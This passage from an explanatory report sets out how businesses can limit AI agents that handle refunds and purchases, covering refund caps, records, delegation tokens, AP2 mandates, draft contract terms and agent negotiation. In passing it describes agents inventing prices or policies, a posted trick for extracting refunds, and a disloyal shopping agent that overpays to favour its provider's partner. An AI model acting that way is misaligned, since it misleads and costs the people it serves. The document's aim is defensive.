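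Without any checks, the shop loses £6,400 a month on 320 wrong small refunds and £12,000 on 80 wrong large ones.

| Who approves refunds | Remaining losses | Cost of review | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot alone | £18,400 | £0 | £18,400 |
| Staff above £50, the bot below | £7,600 | £6,000 | £13,600 |
| Staff for every refund | £1,840 | £30,000 | £31,840 |

Checking a refund costs £1.50 and prevents an average loss of £2.70 if the refund is large (2% × £150 × 90%), but only 36p if it is small.

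The same arithmetic gives a rough way to choose the cap. A check breaks even when the possible overpayment equals the cost of the check divided by the error rate times the share of errors that staff catch. Here that is £1.50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9), or about £83. If a wrong refund loses the shop the whole amount, staff should check refunds above about £83, so a £50 cap is slightly too cautious. The £50 cap would be right if the bot wrongly approved one refund in 30.

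The shop has to measure its own error rate, because public tests of agents count other kinds of failure too. Staff could recheck 500 randomly chosen small refunds each month for £750, and at a 2% error rate they would expect to find about ten mistakes. They should recheck some refusals too, since the table leaves those out.

The result depends heavily on how carefully staff check. Only one in 50 of the refunds they see is wrong, and South and colleagues warn that people who are often asked for approval start to give it without looking properly. If the reviewers catch half the wrong refunds instead of 90%, the checks cost as much as the £6,000 of losses they prevent. The shop can guard against this by showing reviewers the order record and the customer's own words, not just the model's summary, and by occasionally adding a refund it knows is wrong. A second AI agent is a poor replacement for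 the reviewers if it shares the first one's weaknesses, as the AI manager in Anthropic's office shop did.

A cap on each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds. If someone posts a successful trick online and 2,000 people each obtain £50 in an afternoon, the shop loses £100,000 without staff seeing any of the requests. Suppose the shop normally pays out about £13,000 a day in automatic refunds. If staff had to approve every refund once the daily total reached £20,000, the shop would lose less than £20,000 to the trick that day. Honest customers would also have to wait for approval, so the shop should set the limit high enough that it rarely takes effect.

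### Confirmation, records and correction

Before an agent completes a purchase or changes a contract, the software should show the customer the item, the price and any deadline, and ask her to confirm them. This catches her typing errors, and can also catch the company's errors if the details come from its records. At BMW Toronto, a confirmation step that compared the bot's offer with the dealership's valuation would have revealed the gap of about $7,000 before the customer saw the offer.

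A confirmation message is of little use to the company if the model writes it. If the bot invents a price of £80 and asks the customer to confirm it, and the customer agrees, the exchange only gives the customer better evidence of a contract.

Companies need records of more than the conversation. A transcript shows that the bot said "60 days", but not whether it took the figure from an old policy or invented it. To find out, the company also needs the prompt version, the passages the software retrieved, every tool call and its result, and any staff approval. It should also record which notice the customer saw. These records help a careful company show that it took care. They will sometimes prove the customer's case instead, but the company can then settle early. They also contain personal data, so the company has to decide how long it can justify keeping them.

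Good records also let an organisation correct mistakes quickly. Suppose the cookery school's bot tells 40 students on Monday that they can cancel up to a week before their course. If the school finds the error on Tuesday, it can search its records and email all 40 while they still have time to cancel under the real rule. If it waits for the first complaint, it could owe up to £200,000. The school should also turn off the faulty function at once, which is easier if it can do so without shutting down the whole service.

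### How another company can check an agent's authority

A notice suits a human customer, but when two companies' systems deal with each other, one system can check the other's authority automatically. South and colleagues call this authenticated delegation. They propose building it on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that already let people sign in to one service through another or give an app access to their calendar.

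Suppose a restaurant wants an agent to buy food from a wholesaler. The manager signs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there, and then issues a delegation token, a digital document that might allow the agent to spend up to £2,000 a week on food until 31 December. The token refers to two others, one that identifies the manager and one that identifies the agent. It carries the manager's digital signature, a code that only the manager's secret key can produce and that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The wholesaler's software checks the signature, expiry date and spending limit, and whether the manager has revoked the token.

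If the agent orders £5,000 of lobster, the wholesaler can see before delivery that the order exceeds the agent's authority. The restaurant is safer from its agent's mistakes, and the wholesaler doesn't have to guess what the agent may do. South and colleagues expect such checks to reduce the need for the doctrine of apparent authority, because outsiders would no longer have to rely on appearances. The checks work only if the token includes the relevant limit and the wholesaler reads it. A token with only the wording "may buy food" would not settle a dispute about the lobster.

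A valid token also doesn't prove that the manager had the right to bind the restaurant. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that links each agent to a responsible person or company, with legal terms that software would evaluate each time the agent acts. They consider such infrastructure essential to any economy with AI agents. That seems too strong for a wholesaler, which can ask a new customer who may sign orders, as it does now. The proposal is more useful where agents arrange deals between companies that have never met.

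Authenticated delegation also has practical drawbacks. Users may have to authorise an agent separately at each service, and the identity provider may be able to track the agent across services. South and colleagues also acknowledge that the system sometimes depends on the other company to enforce the limits, so the restaurant should cap the agent's payments on its own side too.

### Signed mandates for purchases

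Payment companies are working on a narrower version of the same idea. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a mandate is a signed digital record of what a customer has authorised a shopping agent to buy and how the agent may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps.

Suppose a customer's agent finds a coat for £80. The shop signs a description of the purchase, including the price, and sends it to the agent. A program with no language model shows the purchase to the customer, and she signs two mandates. The checkout mandate proves to the shop that she approved this purchase, and the payment mandate proves to the payment companies that she approved this payment.

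If she won't be there to approve the purchase, she signs "open" mandates in advance, which might allow any navy coat under £90. When the agent finds one, it signs "closed" mandates for that coat with its own key, and the shop's software checks them against her conditions. AP2 requires deterministic code to do all such checks, even if a company uses a language model for everything else. The agent may not reuse the open mandates unless it receives a rejection, so it can't use one permission to buy two coats.

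The most useful part for the shop is its own signature. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, requires the checkout mandate to contain the terms that the business signed. If the shop's bot talks about 80% off but its checkout software signs a price of £100, an agent's mandate for £20 will fail the check. This protection disappears if the bot can enter the discount in the checkout itself, because the shop will then have signed the mistaken price.

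Mandates help little with a bot's other statements, such as a false answer about returns or a promise of a later refund, because these are not part of the checkout. AP2 also leaves others to handle disputes, though it supplies evidence of what each side approved. PayPal, which plans to support the protocol, says accountability rests with the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not the agent.

These systems were still developing in 2026. In April the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard a related system called Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines what the customer authorised and Verifiable Intent proves it. In July, *AP2*, a guide by the software vendor Lumar, put adoption at "early pilots". On 1 September EMVCo (2026), which manages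 technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework for tracking ongoing permissions, such as monthly budgets. PYMNTS noted that adopting it was voluntary. Companies were already launching shopping agents and agents for merchants, according to *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (McConvey, 2026).

### The European Law Institute's draft terms

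A signed limit shows that an agent exceeded it, but not who pays for the result. Businesses that trade regularly can settle that in a contract, and Article 7 of the UNCITRAL model law gives priority to a procedure they have agreed. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers wording for such a contract. The text, dated 28 May 2026, is a working draft. The governing bodies of the European Law Institute (ELI), which proposes improvements to European law, had not approved it.

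Under the draft, each business accepts the legal effects of what its own system does. Neither may challenge a contract solely because no human supervised the system. Each also promises to configure its system to match the limits in the contract. Suppose a bakery and a flour merchant agree that their agents may trade up to 200 kilograms at a time, and the bakery's agent orders 2,000.

The bakery may be able to reject the order as an "unexpected outcome". The businesses can define that term by the limits in their contract, by what both could reasonably expect, or by the settings the bakery chose for its own system in accordance with the contract. The contractual limits are the clearest test because both businesses can read them. A definition based on the bakery's settings is riskier for the merchant, which can't see them.

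The draft offers four ways to deal with an unexpected order. The simplest releases the bakery automatically, so the bakery could wait and mention the error only if the price of flour fell. Another requires the bakery to object promptly so that the two businesses can review the order together, but seems to release the bakery only if the merchant agrees. The other two let the bakery reject the order by giving prompt notice, and one of them states that the bakery must otherwise honour the order. That version is probably the best for most traders, because it protects a business from an unexpected order but gives it a strong reason to look for errors every day.

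The businesses can also list the AI systems they may use. Under an optional term, if the bakery switches to an unlisted system, such as a cheaper model, it is responsible for the results, must compensate the merchant for any losses and can't claim that an order was unexpected.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner say these terms would need changes to take account of the law on unfair terms before a shop could use them in its conditions for consumers. In 2025 the Institute adopted separate model rules for digital assistants that consumers use to make contracts, but those are proposals for legislation.

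### When a customer's agent bargains with the company's

Agents can already close deals with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold real goods on Slack for the company's employees, and no human approved the deals. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026) reports that 69 employees with $100 each made 186 deals worth more than $4,000. People with more advanced models did better, and those with weaker models didn't seem to notice they were doing worse. A shop whose agent is weaker than its customers' agents could likewise lose a few pounds on every sale without agreeing to a price that looks wrong, so it would have to watch its average margin as well as individual deals.

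*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers' agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price below their limit instead of asking for a better one. Across the budgets tested, the highest and lowest price reductions that agents won differed by nearly 9%. A seller's agent might similarly accept the first offer above its minimum price if its prompt mentions that minimum. The shop can avoid this by leaving the figure out of the prompt and having its software block any offer below it.

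*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested agents on supply contracts. They reached agreement in 98 to 99% of cases but took about three rounds, while a theoretically ideal pair would have needed 1 to 1.5. The study counted delay as lost value, and by that measure the agents kept only about two-thirds of the value available to them. A limit on the number of rounds would reduce such delays and stop a customer's agent from prolonging a negotiation indefinitely.

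The cap in the payment system works the same way when the customer uses an AI agent, because the refund function applies it to every request. Notices are less dependable, because the customer's agent may skip them or not pass them on, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat the customer as having read them. The company should put the restriction in the offer, in a form that software can read, such as "provisional until our checkout signs it". This also lets the company be open about its agent's authority without revealing its lowest price. Buyers who knew the agent could go down to £70 would have little reason to pay £80.

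Confirmation loses most of its value if the agent that made a mistake also confirms the deal a fraction of a second later. It still works as a check if software compares the deal with conditions the customer signed earlier, or if the customer personally approves an unusual purchase. Approval by the company's staff is also effective, but it takes minutes while agents answer in seconds, so the company's offer should remain provisional until an employee approves it and expire if nobody does.

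Records become more useful if both sides sign them, because neither can then change its version of the conversation. Wrong prices become harder to correct quickly, because the customer's agent may accept one before anyone at the shop has seen it. The shop could hold unusual orders for a few hours before dispatch while it works out whether it can rely on the legal doctrine of mistake, although the delay would not cancel a contract.

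The company also has to know whom it is dealing with. South and colleagues give the example of a fraudster's agent that impersonates a hospital and submits false claims to an insurer's agent. Signed credentials on both sides make this much harder. They also let the company identify which person or business to hold to the agreement. Riedl and Desai describe this question as a gap in how computer scientists think about agents. The company can still lose track of the responsible party if the customer's agent passes the job to another agent, which the current AP2 specification doesn't cover.

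No safeguard on the company's side protects the customer from a disloyal agent. Riedl and Desai imagine a customer who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 but buys it at $450, because the agent's provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. A mandate would not reveal this, since both prices are within the limit. The law would have to address this by imposing duties on the provider.

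### Do tight limits make the agent useless?

The objection is right about limits that require staff to approve everything an agent does. A company buys an agent so that its staff don't have to handle every case. Under such limits, customers wait as long as before, and the company pays for both the agent and the staff. In the example with 100,000 conversations, checking every refund would cost £30,000 a month to prevent losses of £16,560.

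This objection is much weaker against limits that depend on the sum at stake. With the £50 cap, only 4,000 of the 100,000 conversations need staff approval, and even in those the bot has already found the order and collected the facts. Some limits take almost nothing away, such as a ban on refunding more than the customer paid, because no honest customer needs a larger refund.

Phillips wants an AI system's permissions restricted because it can repeat a mistake faster and on a larger scale than a person can. He still thinks it would be wrong to give up on AI because of one bad offer. Human employees also work under limits and make expensive mistakes, and he points out that any car dealer can recall managers who overpaid for a trade-in or missed damage.

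The company can loosen a limit as it gathers evidence that the bot makes fewer mistakes. If the shop finds from its monthly samples that the bot now wrongly approves 1% of refunds instead of 2%, the break-even figure doubles to about £167, and the shop can raise the cap. It can also set different caps for different types of request. A bot that handles late parcels reliably but often misjudges damage claims might have a cap of £100 for late parcels and £20 for damage.

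A bot that negotiates prices would be pointless if an employee had to approve every deal, so a minimum price set in the software is the better control. Unusual cases are harder, because a fixed limit also prevents the bot from making sensible exceptions. If a customer's coat fell apart on the way to a funeral, for example, the shop might gladly pay more than its policy requires. The bot can't approve that payment, but it can explain the circumstances to an employee with the authority to do so.
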